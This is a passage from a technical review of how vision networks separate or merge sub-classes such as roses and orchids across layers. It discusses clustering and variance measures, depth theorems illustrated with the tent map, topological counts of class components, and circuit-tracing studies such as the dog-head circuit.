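Jiang and colleagues point out that a hyperparameter can produce a correlation between a measure and generalisation in two ways. It may change the measure, which in turn improves generalisation, or it may affect both independently. The granulated coefficient does not distinguish between these cases. They call it only a "small step" towards finding causes and propose a stricter test based on conditional independence, which Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer did not use.

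For data augmentation, all the clustering measures have a coefficient of 1.0 on all three sets of networks, which means that whenever two networks differed only in augmentation, the one that generalised better also had the higher clustering score. Separating the sub-classes may have improved its accuracy. But training on shifted and flipped copies could also have taught the network to ignore an object's position, which would independently improve its accuracy and make its sub-classes easier to separate.

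The timing does not settle the question either. In three residual networks that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tracked, the differences in clustering between good and poor generalisers arose mostly early in training. Large increases in the clustering measures coincided with increases in training accuracy, so better features in general could explain both.

In his thesis, Carbonnelle acknowledges that the causal claim still rests on correlations and informal arguments. He adds a fifth measure, which uses only the network's output. To compute it, he blends two images of the same superclass in varying proportions and records how far the predicted probability of that superclass drops. If the network treats sub-classes as separate clusters, the drop should be larger between a rose and an orchid than between two roses. This measure's coefficient is only 0.48, about the same as the best sharpness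 measure on the same networks. Separation in the network's output is therefore much more weakly related to generalisation than separation in its internal representations.

A more direct test would change the separation while keeping the hyperparameters fixed, for example by adding a loss term that rewards separation. Jiang and colleagues warn that even this can mislead, because the extra term may make training harder, or the training algorithm may already have the same effect without it.

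### Variance is a poor guide to what a network computes

Another weakness of neuron variance and layer variance is that they can reflect differences in background, lighting or position within a class, as well as in sub-class. A neuron that responds to green backgrounds may vary widely across images of flowers without distinguishing roses from orchids. The two measures that use sub-class names avoid this error, but Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer could apply them to only one of their three sets of networks.

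A distinction can also affect a network's output while accounting for little of the variance in its representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard one indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both tasks perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still got the easy output right every time but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance.

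They confirmed that the low-variance direction, which encoded the hard feature, had a causal role. Shifting the representation along it reversed the output for the hard feature without changing the output for the easy one, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature also needed a smaller shift than the easy one, so ranking the features' importance by variance would have put them in the wrong order.

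The amount of variance a feature took up also depended on how the network was trained. Features that appeared more often in the data took up more, and learning the hard feature first narrowed the gap between it and the easy one without closing it. With moderate dropout, networks trained with the optimiser Adam represented the hard feature slightly more strongly, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent still represented the easy one more strongly. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer varied both dropout and the optimiser, among other settings, so some of the differences in variance between their networks may come from these settings rather than from how the networks treat sub-classes.

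Which features a network represents most strongly also depends on its architecture. On synthetic pictures of single objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly and residual networks represented shape most strongly, although both kinds learned colour fastest. The residual networks' bias towards shape reversed when the pictures contained three objects and the labels had only two values.

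These results do not invalidate the neuron variance measure, which divides by each neuron's overall spread and so ignores the scale of its responses. But this correction may not be enough, because Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases when they examined neurons one at a time. Their networks also had to output both features. A network trained on the label "flower" never has to output whether a flower is a rose, so the variance linked to that distinction is even less constrained.

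### Two kinds of class in residual networks

Variance can't show whether a class consists of separate modes, either. A neuron's responses to a class have a standard deviation of 1 if they are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, but also if half are at −1 and half at 1. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (Jamroż and Kurdziel, 2023) looks at the shape of each class's response distribution instead.

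They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, with its 100 original labels, and on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs. For each class, they fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the representations, without fixing the number of components in advance, and calculated the density of the images under this mixture. In the later parts of the networks, the classes fell into two distinct groups, one with much higher density than the other.

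The average distance between images of a class was no smaller in the high-density group, so those classes were not simply more compact, but their distributions were much further from a single Gaussian. Jamroż and Kurdziel conclude that a high-density class probably consists of several tight modes with space between them. They did not report how many modes because their estimates were unreliable, and they did not check whether the modes match recognisable sub-classes. The two groups did not appear in a plain convolutional network trained in the same way, so the data alone cannot explain them.

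Jamroż and Kurdziel found signs that networks do worse on the high-density classes, which suggests that separate modes do not always improve generalisation. Their memorisation score is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after training on it, minus the same probability when the image was left out. Average memorisation rose abruptly on the high-density side of the boundary between the two groups. Networks that had not trained on the images also classified them less accurately there, and the classes were less robust to adversarial perturbations.

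This does not contradict the survey, which compares different networks on the same classes, whereas Jamroż and Kurdziel compare different classes within a network. A class with many rare sub-classes is hard for any network because each sub-class has few training examples. Having many sub-classes may also be why the class has separate modes. Keeping those modes apart could still be the best way to classify examples of that class.

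### Compact classes also predict generalisation

Other surveys link good generalisation to compact classes. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) predicts the gap between training and test performance from a hidden layer's Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the scatter within classes with the distance between them. According to *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023), the winning team in a 2020 competition to predict generalisation combined this index with the network's accuracy on blended training images.

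Different loss functions show a similar pattern. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) reports that the losses and regularisers that beat plain cross-entropy on ImageNet accuracy all reduced the relative variance within classes in the last hidden layer. It links this reduction to their poorer transfer to new tasks.

Both kinds of result could hold in the same network. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's scores depend on the neurons and layers with the strongest separation, and their variance measures drop sharply just before the output. A network might therefore distinguish sub-classes in a few neurons or in earlier layers and still bring the examples of each class close together at the end. Testing this would require computing both kinds of measure at each layer of the same networks.

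A more recent survey suggests that variety within classes matters most when a network has to learn new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, then used linear probes to test them on other classes. Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on this test. Those whose classes varied in more directions relevant to classification generally did better.

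Chou and colleagues then compared pairs of published ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. In one pair, the more accurate network scored 80.9% on ImageNet against 78.0%, but its classes had a lower effective dimension, 8.6 against 11.1. A linear probe on its features reached 25.9% on a dataset of aircraft models, against 42.8% for the other network. Over all the pairs for which they made a prediction, they picked the better network in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) using their geometric measures. Choosing the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

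The advantage did not extend to corrupted images of the original classes, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. High dimension alone does not ensure good generalisation, since untrained networks also have it and generalise poorly. Like the earlier survey, this one is correlational, and it did not test whether the extra directions separate sub-classes or reflect other differences between images.

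## Depth: theory and layer-by-layer measurements

Measurements at successive layers can show at what depth a network separates or merges its sub-classes, which the surveys' single score per network can't. These measurements are easier to interpret with some idea of what extra layers make possible. A one-dimensional example shows how a deep network can merge hundreds of modes with only twenty neurons.

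### Folding a line

Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the examples sit at the multiples of 1/8. The odd multiples belong to class A and the even ones to class B. Class A then has four modes, each with an example of class B on either side.

The tent map is T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Since T(x) = T(1 − x), it folds the interval [0, 1] in the middle and stretches the result back to its original length. The table shows the nine examples through three folds.

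| Input x | Class | After one fold | After two folds | After three folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | B | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/8 | A | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/8 | A | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3/4 | B | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7/8 | A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first fold reduces the four modes of class A to two, and the second reduces them to one. Class A is then at ½ with class B on both sides, at 0 and 1, so a linear output still could not separate the classes. The third fold brings the two groups of class B together, and a threshold at ½ then classifies everything correctly.

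Each fold works like the earlier example with two ReLU neurons. The neurons keep x = 1/8 and x = 7/8 apart, at (1/8, 0) and (7/8, 3/8), and the weights 2 and −4 then map both to ¼. The next layer's neurons receive this merged value, so they handle both modes at once.

With n folds and examples at the multiples of 1/2ⁿ, the network merges 2ⁿ⁻¹ modes of class A using n hidden layers of two neurons each. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 neurons. Each neuron adds at most one bend to the output, so m neurons give at most m + 1 straight pieces. The output has to cross the threshold between every two neighbouring examples, or 2ⁿ times in total, and each straight piece can cross only once.

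| Folds n | Modes of class A | Neurons in the folding network | Neurons in one hidden layer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 512 | 20 | 1,023 |

For two or three folds, depth makes little difference. For ten, it reduces the number of neurons by a factor of at least 50.

### What the theorems cover

The construction comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, who also proves that a shallow network can't do well by getting most of the points right. With 2ᵏ alternating points, any ReLU network with l layers and at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) neurons per layer misclassifies at least a sixth of them. For k = 23, that rules out two layers of 512 neurons each. A network with at most two neurons in each of 46 layers makes no errors on the same 8.4 million points. (His folds take two layers each because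 he adds an outer ReLU, which has no effect between 0 and 1.)

The proof relies on counting linear pieces. The sum of two piecewise linear functions has at most about as many pieces as the two have together, whereas composing them can multiply the number of pieces. An extra neuron in a shallow network therefore corrects a fixed number of points, while an extra layer can correct a fixed fraction of them.

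*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result to inputs of any dimension and to other models, including convolutional networks with max pooling. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons can approximate closely. The theorem shows an advantage in neuron count only for large k. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 neurons, and the theorem rules out only shallow networks with up to 1,024. At k = 20, the numbers are 24,012 and about a million.

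*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this advantage already exists in one dimension, so it comes from repeated composition and not from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the theorem establishes only that a compact deep network exists, not that gradient descent would find it.

Folding also depends on how the modes are arranged. The tent map can merge hundreds of them with a few neurons because they lie in mirror-image positions at every scale. In the same work, Telgarsky proves that if the labels are random and there are enough points relative to the number of weights and layers, the network will very probably misclassify at least a quarter of the points, whatever values its weights take. Depth therefore doesn't let a small network merge many modes that have no regular relationship.

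Some photographs do have this kind of symmetry. A horse that faces left is roughly the mirror image of one that faces right. If a template u changes sign when a picture is mirrored, then ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(−u·x) has the same value for a picture and its mirror image, so two neurons can merge the two modes. Roses and orchids have no such simple relationship in pixel space, although earlier layers might create one.

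### How pathways change with depth in the folding network

Removing neurons from the three-fold network shows that its pathways are partly separate at first and shared later. The neuron ReLU(x − ½) in the first layer is off for the modes at 1/8 and 3/8. Without it, the network assigns the modes at 5/8 and 7/8 to class B but still classifies the other two modes of class A correctly. The other first-layer neuron, ReLU(x), is on for all four modes, and the network misclassifies all four without it.

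By the third layer, no neuron is specific to one mode of class A, because all four modes arrive with the value ½. Removing that layer's first neuron makes all four fail. A researcher who tested only the last hidden layer would conclude that the network has a single pathway for class A and would miss the neuron in the first layer that only two of the modes need.

### Training deeper networks on known clusters

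Carbonnelle examined how depth affects what networks learn on a two-dimensional problem with two classes, one of which consists of two clusters. He trained 50 models with different starting weights at each depth, from linear models to three-layer networks, and mapped their average prediction across the plane. The linear models did not distinguish the two clusters, while the decision boundaries of the three-layer networks tended to wrap around them.

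The linear result follows from the convexity limit. The result for three layers adds evidence about what training finds, which the theorems can't provide. But the maps show only the output, so they don't show whether different neurons handled the two clusters, and averaging over 50 networks can hide differences between them.

Carbonnelle looked at individual neurons in networks trained on SynthClust, his data set of 30 noisy clusters in two classes. A network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons reached a test accuracy of 97.68%, compared with 96.1% for the network with one hidden layer. The comparison does not isolate depth, because he also trained the deeper network for 1,000 steps instead of 400 and added batch normalisation, which standardises the mean and spread of each neuron's pre-activations.

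He plotted five neurons from each layer, chosen for their large outgoing weights. The winner-take-most pattern appeared in the first three layers and in some neurons of the fourth. This resembles the strategy of keeping modes separate early and combining them late, but he did not test this by removing neurons.

Neurons that singled out one cluster from all the others appeared in several places, such as the second layer. Carbonnelle suggests that this happens because an early neuron in the deeper network affects the output through several further layers. In the network with one hidden layer, whether a stronger activation lowers the loss on an example depends on the example's class. The further layers weaken this link, so the training signal for an early neuron can differ between clusters with the same label.

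With a learning rate 27 times smaller, the five-layer network's accuracy fell to 84.07%. This is no better than a single averaged template, so the extra layers brought no visible benefit in this run. The average responses to the clusters hardly changed in the first layers, and the winner-take-most pattern did not appear. The first layers may not have moved far enough to specialise.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's survey of residual networks on photographs from the CIFAR-100 superclasses included networks that differed only in depth, by a factor of 1.5. In these comparisons, their four measures of sub-class separation had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.69 with generalisation. One version of sharpness had a slightly higher correlation, 0.72, so this comparison does not favour separation as the reason depth helps.

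### Separation rises, then variance drops

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also computed their measures at each layer and averaged them over 64 networks of equal depth. All four measures tended to rise with depth. In the layer just before the output, the two variance measures dropped sharply, but the two that use sub-class names did not.

Some of the rise in the neuron measures may be due to selection. These measures used the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, and the later layers of residual networks usually have more neurons to choose from. Selection can't explain the whole pattern, because the silhouette score, which uses all the neurons in a layer, also rose.

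The measures behave differently near the output because only the variance measures depend on the spread of the whole data set. The made-up distances below show how a network can separate roses from orchids more clearly and still bring them closer together relative to their distance from trees.

| Layer | Flowers to trees | Roses to orchids | Spread within a sub-class | Roses to orchids, in units of that spread | Roses to orchids, relative to flowers to trees |
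|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 100% |
| Last hidden | 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5% |

Between the middle and last hidden layers, the distance between roses and orchids shrinks to a quarter, but the spread within each sub-class shrinks even more, so a probe could tell the sub-classes apart more easily. Flowers and trees also move much further apart, which makes the distance between roses and orchids small compared with the distance between the two classes. Sub-class separation and merging can therefore both increase with depth, which is consistent with neural collapse.

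### Easier to read does not mean more information

A layer computes its activations from the layer before it, so it can't contain more information about the sub-class than that layer did. The same applies to residual networks, where some connections skip layers, if we compare the outputs of successive blocks. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, credit Alain and Bengio with observing that a linear readout may still become more accurate with depth, because later layers arrange the information in a more convenient form. Rising probe accuracy for roses and orchids therefore means that the network has made the distinction easier to read.

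In Nguyen and Kornblith's ResNet-50, cluster quality rose less steadily with depth than probe accuracy did, and it varied even between layers of the same residual block. Good clusters require a more specific arrangement of activations than an accurate probe does. A residual block adds its result to its input, so its inner layers need only compute a correction. One plausible explanation for the variation is that this correction can be poorly clustered while the sum remains well organised.

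The clustering profile also changes during training. For most of Nguyen and Kornblith's training sets, the scores across the layers fluctuated substantially throughout training. For the shuffled superclasses, which combine unrelated objects, the scores in most of the network stayed about the same after the first quarter of training, and only the final fully connected layers continued to improve. A profile from a single point in training may therefore be reliable for unrelated sub-classes but not for natural ones.

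### Two kinds of bag

Hoyt and Owen found a class whose modes are clearly visible in a network's early blocks and merge in later ones. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They drew a t-SNE plot of the test images after each of the network's 16 blocks.

The class "bag" formed two widely separated groups up to layer 49 of 177. One contained bags with a handle well above the body. The other contained clutches, which have no strap, and satchels whose strap lies close to the bag. The groups had connected by about layer 91 and appeared to form a single group by layer 163 or 173. The network classified 983 of the 1,000 test bags correctly, so this apparent merging did little or no harm to its accuracy on bags.

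While the bags merged, other classes separated. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots were connected at first. Sandals separated by layer 69, and sneakers and ankle boots by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts became properly distinct only at the last block. Merging and separation can happen in the same layers because they affect different pairs of groups. Bags stood apart from the other classes early on, so the remaining layers could bring the two kinds of bag together without mixing them with other classes.

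The evidence for merging comes from t-SNE plots, which Hoyt and Owen made separately for each layer after reducing the data to 50 dimensions, so distances in the plots may not reflect distances in the original data. A probe for the type of bag would show whether the distinction had disappeared or had only become too small to affect the plot.

Pretraining on ImageNet may also partly explain the early groups. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights, showed no separate groups in its first layers. Cats and dogs, which have different labels, stayed closely connected until near the output.

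### Counting the pieces of a class

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) count the pieces of each class instead of relying on a two-dimensional picture. They use Betti numbers, which describe the shape of a set. The zeroth Betti number, β₀, is the number of separate pieces, or connected components, and β₁ is the number of holes like the one in a ring. A class with five separate modes has β₀ = 5, which falls to 1 if the modes merge into one connected group.

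In one of their examples, five disks inside a square form one class and the rest of the square forms the other. They trained a ReLU network with three neurons per layer to perfect accuracy and counted the components of the disk class at successive layers.

| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components of the disk class | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the merging takes place between layers 5 and 7. The network's folds resemble those of the tent map, but training found them.

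In more than 10,000 experiments on simulated and real data, Naitzat and colleagues found that each class nearly always ended up as a single piece without holes. For a given data set and architecture, the changes followed a similar course across training runs. By contrast, clusters within natural superclasses often change from run to run. This difference is less surprising given the data, because training runs are much less likely to differ on disks with clear gaps between them than on two kinds of flower that look alike.

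Counting components in a finite sample requires choosing a distance within which points count as connected. Too small a distance splits a single cloud into many pieces, and too large a distance joins separate modes. Naitzat and colleagues choose a suitable distance using persistent homology, which tracks components and holes as the distance changes. Even so, a single component doesn't mean that the modes coincide, as the earlier example of flowers spread evenly along a line shows.

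### Do ReLUs merge modes more easily?

The number of components fell faster in networks with ReLUs than with tanh, a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. Naitzat and colleagues explain this by noting that tanh never gives two inputs the same value. A continuous map with a continuous inverse can't change the number of components, so they argue that tanh networks can change it only through rounding errors. A ReLU layer, by contrast, can collapse a complicated part of the data to a single point.

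The argument holds only if the network's linear maps are also invertible. A matrix that deletes a direction can merge modes after either activation function. In the earlier example with class A at −2 and 2 and class B at 0, we can replace the two ReLUs with tanh(x − 1) and tanh(−x − 1). Their sum is about −0.23 at both modes of class A and −1.52 at class B, so it merges the two modes exactly, without any rounding, and keeps class B apart. Merging therefore does not require ReLUs, though they may make it faster because they can merge modes in addition to the linear maps.

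The importance of linear maps may also explain why width matters. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that narrow layers simplified the data faster than wide ones, and that networks whose layers became steadily narrower forced larger changes. A layer with fewer neurons than the one before it must delete at least one direction of its input, while a layer of equal width need not.

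A network's depth affects where the modes of a class merge. Naitzat and colleagues found that the first layers mainly bend and stretch the data, while most changes in the number of components and holes come later. When they made a network shallower, this simplification became concentrated in the last layers, whereas in deeper networks it was spread more evenly. A fixed layer number, or even a fixed fraction of the depth, is therefore a poor guide to where the modes merge.

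These results seem to conflict with the rising separation of sub-classes in the CIFAR-100 networks because the inputs differ. The five disks are already separate in the input, so the network only has to merge them. Photographs of roses and orchids overlap in pixel space, where background and lighting can matter more than the kind of flower. A network has to reduce that irrelevant variation before the two sub-classes can form distinct groups. Their separation can then rise through many layers and fall, relative to the distance between classes, just before the output.

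### Broad groups first

ImageNet networks trained on all 1,000 labels form their groups in a different order. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) estimated how densely images fill each part of the representation and looked for peaks, regions where images crowd together. Early layers had a single peak. Later layers had several, first for broad categories and then for narrower ones, and peaks for single classes appeared abruptly near the output. The researchers compare this transition to nucleation, in which droplets or crystals start to form in a fluid.

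*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the sequence in a ResNet-152. The density still had a single peak in the network's third group of convolutional layers. Between layers 142 and 153, the peaks closely resembled the ImageNet hierarchy, with large groups for animals and for man-made objects. These groups then broke up into small peaks, each containing images of one class.

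The network thus groups animals together before it forms groups for individual kinds of animal, rather than identifying each kind first and then combining them. This does not rule out separate features for each kind in earlier layers, because a single density peak can contain sub-classes that a probe can tell apart, and a few specialised neurons may have little effect on the density of a representation with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

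The fine classes were also training labels here, not hidden sub-classes. If the same network had only the labels "animal" and "artefact", its loss would not reward the final split into single classes. Similar kinds of animal would then probably remain in a broad group, which would fit the weak clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith found within natural superclasses. Training the same architecture separately on each set of labels and comparing the density peaks layer by layer would test this.

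## Tracing sub-class pathways inside vision networks

Clusters and density peaks show where a network's representations of roses and orchids lie, but not whether the network uses the difference between them. To show that the two flowers have separate pathways, a researcher has to find the neurons involved, trace their connections to the network's output, and change them to see what fails.

### What would establish a pathway

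The weights provide one kind of evidence for separate pathways. If a network processes roses and orchids separately, some neurons respond to roses and others to orchids, and both groups excite a later "flower" neuron through positive weights. This pattern makes a pathway plausible, but another route might carry most of the signal.

The other kind of evidence comes from interventions, such as switching off the supposed rose neurons. Even if the network then fails only on roses, those neurons may not be specific to roses. Suppose the network answers "flower" if a score exceeds 1, roses score 1.2, orchids score 3, and one shared neuron adds 0.5 to both scores. Without that neuron, the scores are 0.7 and 2.5, so the network fails only on roses, even though the neuron contributed equally to both scores.

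Switching off other neurons can rule out this explanation. If the network then fails on orchids but not on roses, a difference in difficulty can't account for both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. A further control is to switch off the same number of equally active neurons elsewhere in the layer, which should do much less damage. No one has run any of these tests on Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's "rocket" neuron.

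### Dog heads that face left and right

The clearest candidate for separate processing followed by merging is a circuit for dog heads, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In*. They define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, and they found this one in InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's labels distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog but don't indicate whether a dog is facing left or right, so the two directions are hidden modes of every breed.

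The circuit spans four layers and works as follows:

1. In three successive layers, the network has matching neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog features.
2. At each step, the neurons for one direction inhibit those for the other through negative weights, which sharpens the contrast between them.
3. Some of these neurons detect a head together with a neck, and a head excites them only if it is on the correct side.
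4. Neurons in the final layer receive positive weights from both pathways and respond to heads that face either way.

The last step also accounts for position. The regions where left-facing and right-facing heads excite a final neuron extend from its centre in different directions, so the snout can end up at the same point in both cases.

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They were surprised that training had found it, because the network could have looked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. A made-up miniature of the circuit shows what the separate pathways add. Suppose a dog consists of a snout and a neck, each on the left or the right of the picture. A dog that faces left has its snout on the left and its neck on the right. Let S_L be 1 if there is a snout on the left and 0 otherwise, and define S_R, N_L and N_R in the same way for the other positions.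 The two hidden neurons are

l = ReLU(S_L + N_R − S_R − N_L) and r = ReLU(S_R + N_L − S_L − N_R),

and the output is l + r.

| Snout | Neck | Arrangement | l | r | Output | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Dog facing left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Left | Dog facing right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left | Left | Not a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Right | Not a dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

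A neuron that only counts parts can't distinguish a dog from a jumble, and no other linear score of the four inputs can either, because the two dogs together contain the same four parts as the two jumbles and so have the same average score. The separate pathways let the network check that the parts fit together before it discards the direction.

In this miniature, switching off l abolishes the response to dogs that face left but not to the others, and switching off r does the reverse. Olah and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in the real circuit, parts of a head also influence the later head detectors more directly, without going through the left and right pathways. We can imitate this by adding half the number of parts to the output. A dog that faces left then gives an output of 3, or 1 with l switched off, which is the same as a jumble gives. Whether the network still recognises the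 dog would depend on the later layers.

### How strong the evidence is, and how far it reaches

To identify what each neuron detects, Olah and colleagues looked at the images that activate it most and used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image to increase the neuron's activation. They then read the circuit from the weights between the neurons. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the weights are part of the computation. But they simplify the weights slightly where two convolutions follow each other, by combining them into one linear map and ignoring the ReLU in between.

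*Zoom In* gives more evidence for a simpler feature, neurons that detect curves. It offers seven arguments for these, including that setting the weights by hand largely reproduced the original detectors. For the dog heads, it leaves the corresponding test, editing the weights and checking the predicted effect, to a future article. The weights show that the two pathways exist and join, but there is no measurement of how much the network's recognition of dogs depends on them.

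In addition, Olah and colleagues report the dog-head circuit in only one network. They suspect that similar features and circuits form in many networks, but they call their evidence anecdotal. It consists of a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, that recur in AlexNet, VGG and residual networks.

Left and right are also an unusually convenient pair of modes. The two pathways can be mirror images of each other, which would not work for roses and orchids. Both directions occur in every breed of dog and in many other animals, so the network has many more examples to learn the distinction from than it would for a division within one class.

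Another circuit in the same network shows why the effects of removing single neurons can be hard to interpret. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. Switching off one of these neurons would damage the network's response to both cars and dogs. A pathway for one sub-class may therefore run through neurons that also serve unrelated classes, so intervening on a combination of neurons may isolate it better than intervening on one.

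InceptionV1 does have physically separate routes, because most of its layers consist of parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. However, *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that these branches specialise in types of feature, not kinds of object. In one layer, all 30 neurons for curves and related shapes are in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The paper puts the probability of this occurring by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. Roses and orchids both have curves and colours, so processing either flower would probably involve several branches.

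### One neuron, several kinds of picture

The final neurons of the dog-head circuit respond to two kinds of picture, as do many other neurons, including the output neurons for whole classes. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) developed a way to draw each kind separately. They applied it to a close copy of AlexNet, an early image network with eight layers, using about 1,300 training images per class.

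"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" grouped the images of a class into ten clusters by applying t-SNE and k-means to their representations in the last hidden layer. For each cluster, it averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started feature visualisation from this blurry average. For "bell pepper", the visualisations showed single red peppers, groups of peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", they showed rows of seats and the outside of the building by day and by night.

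Nguyen and colleagues noticed no variety of this kind in the neurons of the first two layers. It appeared in the third layer and increased towards the output, although they picked the examples by hand. One neuron in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. The researchers could not tell whether it combined several detectors or represented a single idea, such as "something underwater".

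Feature visualisation is causal in a limited sense, because every change to the image makes the neuron respond more. However, the starting image may determine which kind of picture appears, and Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters themselves. They got more convincing evidence by starting from a blend of two real images from different clusters. The process often ended at one kind of picture or the other instead of a mixture, which suggests that the neuron's response has separate peaks.

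Separate peaks still don't require separate pathways, as the earlier example of a single neuron with the activation function |x| shows. Nguyen and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Wei and colleagues that comes closer to testing pathways. Wei and colleagues masked part of the gradient's path back through the network, which sometimes produced a second kind of picture for the same output neuron. They found only two kinds per neuron.

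### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, looked one step further back, at what drives a neuron when it responds to different pictures. For neuron k and each neuron i in the layer below, they calculated

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

the activation of neuron i multiplied by the effect of a small change in it on neuron k. They did this for the 100 images that activated neuron k most, then used k-means to divide the resulting lists of contributions into clusters. One neuron, for instance, responded both to shaggy dogs and to mazes, and the two kinds of image excited it through different neurons below.

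When the two neurons are directly connected and neuron k is on, the derivative is the weight between them. Rᵢ is then exactly how much the activation of neuron k would fall without neuron i, as long as neuron k stays on. The calculation therefore describes one real causal step. It does not show how the dog and maze features arose in earlier layers or whether either affects the network's answer, and Dreyer and colleagues did not switch off any of the inputs to find out.

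They applied the method to the layer before the output in three residual networks. To judge the result without human raters, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to compare the crops. Clustering by contributions separated visually different crops better than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer, probably because those activations also reflect things in the image that the neuron ignores, such as an aeroplane above the horizon when the neuron responds to vegetation.

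In the ResNet-50, splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons. Using more than two clusters often brought the clusters closer together. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most neurons respond to one kind of thing.

One counterexample is a neuron for triangular shapes, which responded to both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP placed these in different groups, but the contributions from the layer below did not divide the images this way. Two groups of images can therefore activate a neuron through the same inputs even when they look quite different to a person and another network separates them.

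Most of the pairs in *PURE* come from different classes, such as lipstick and wild boar, so they are not sub-classes of one class. The same calculation would work for the output neuron of a class. If side and front views of a car excited the car output neuron through different inputs, researchers would know which neurons to switch off next.

### A path for every image

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, traced whole routes through a network instead of a single step. They attached a gate to every channel (a group of neurons that detect the same feature at different positions) of a VGG-16. Each gate multiplies the channel's output by a number λ that can't be negative. For one image at a time, they left the network's weights alone and adjusted the gates to minimise

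L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ |λ|,

where f(x) is the network's original prediction for image x and f(x; Λ) its prediction with the gates. The loss L keeps the two predictions close, and the second term pushes as many gates as possible to zero. The channels with open gates form the image's "critical path".

On average, this path contained 13.51% of the channels. Wang and colleagues accepted only gates that preserved the network's top predicted class for each image. In the full network, they then switched off the 1% of each path's channels with the largest gates, about five or six of the network's roughly 4,000 channels. Accuracy fell by almost 34 percentage points. When they switched off the whole path, accuracy fell nearly to zero.

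They also clustered images of the same class by their gates. For tench, a freshwater fish, one group showed the fish from the side, another showed anglers crouching and holding their catch, and a third group contained awkward cases. They did the same for 100 randomly chosen classes and asked people to compare the results with groups based on the activations of the last pooling layer. The raters found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of cases and the activation-based groups more consistent in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest.

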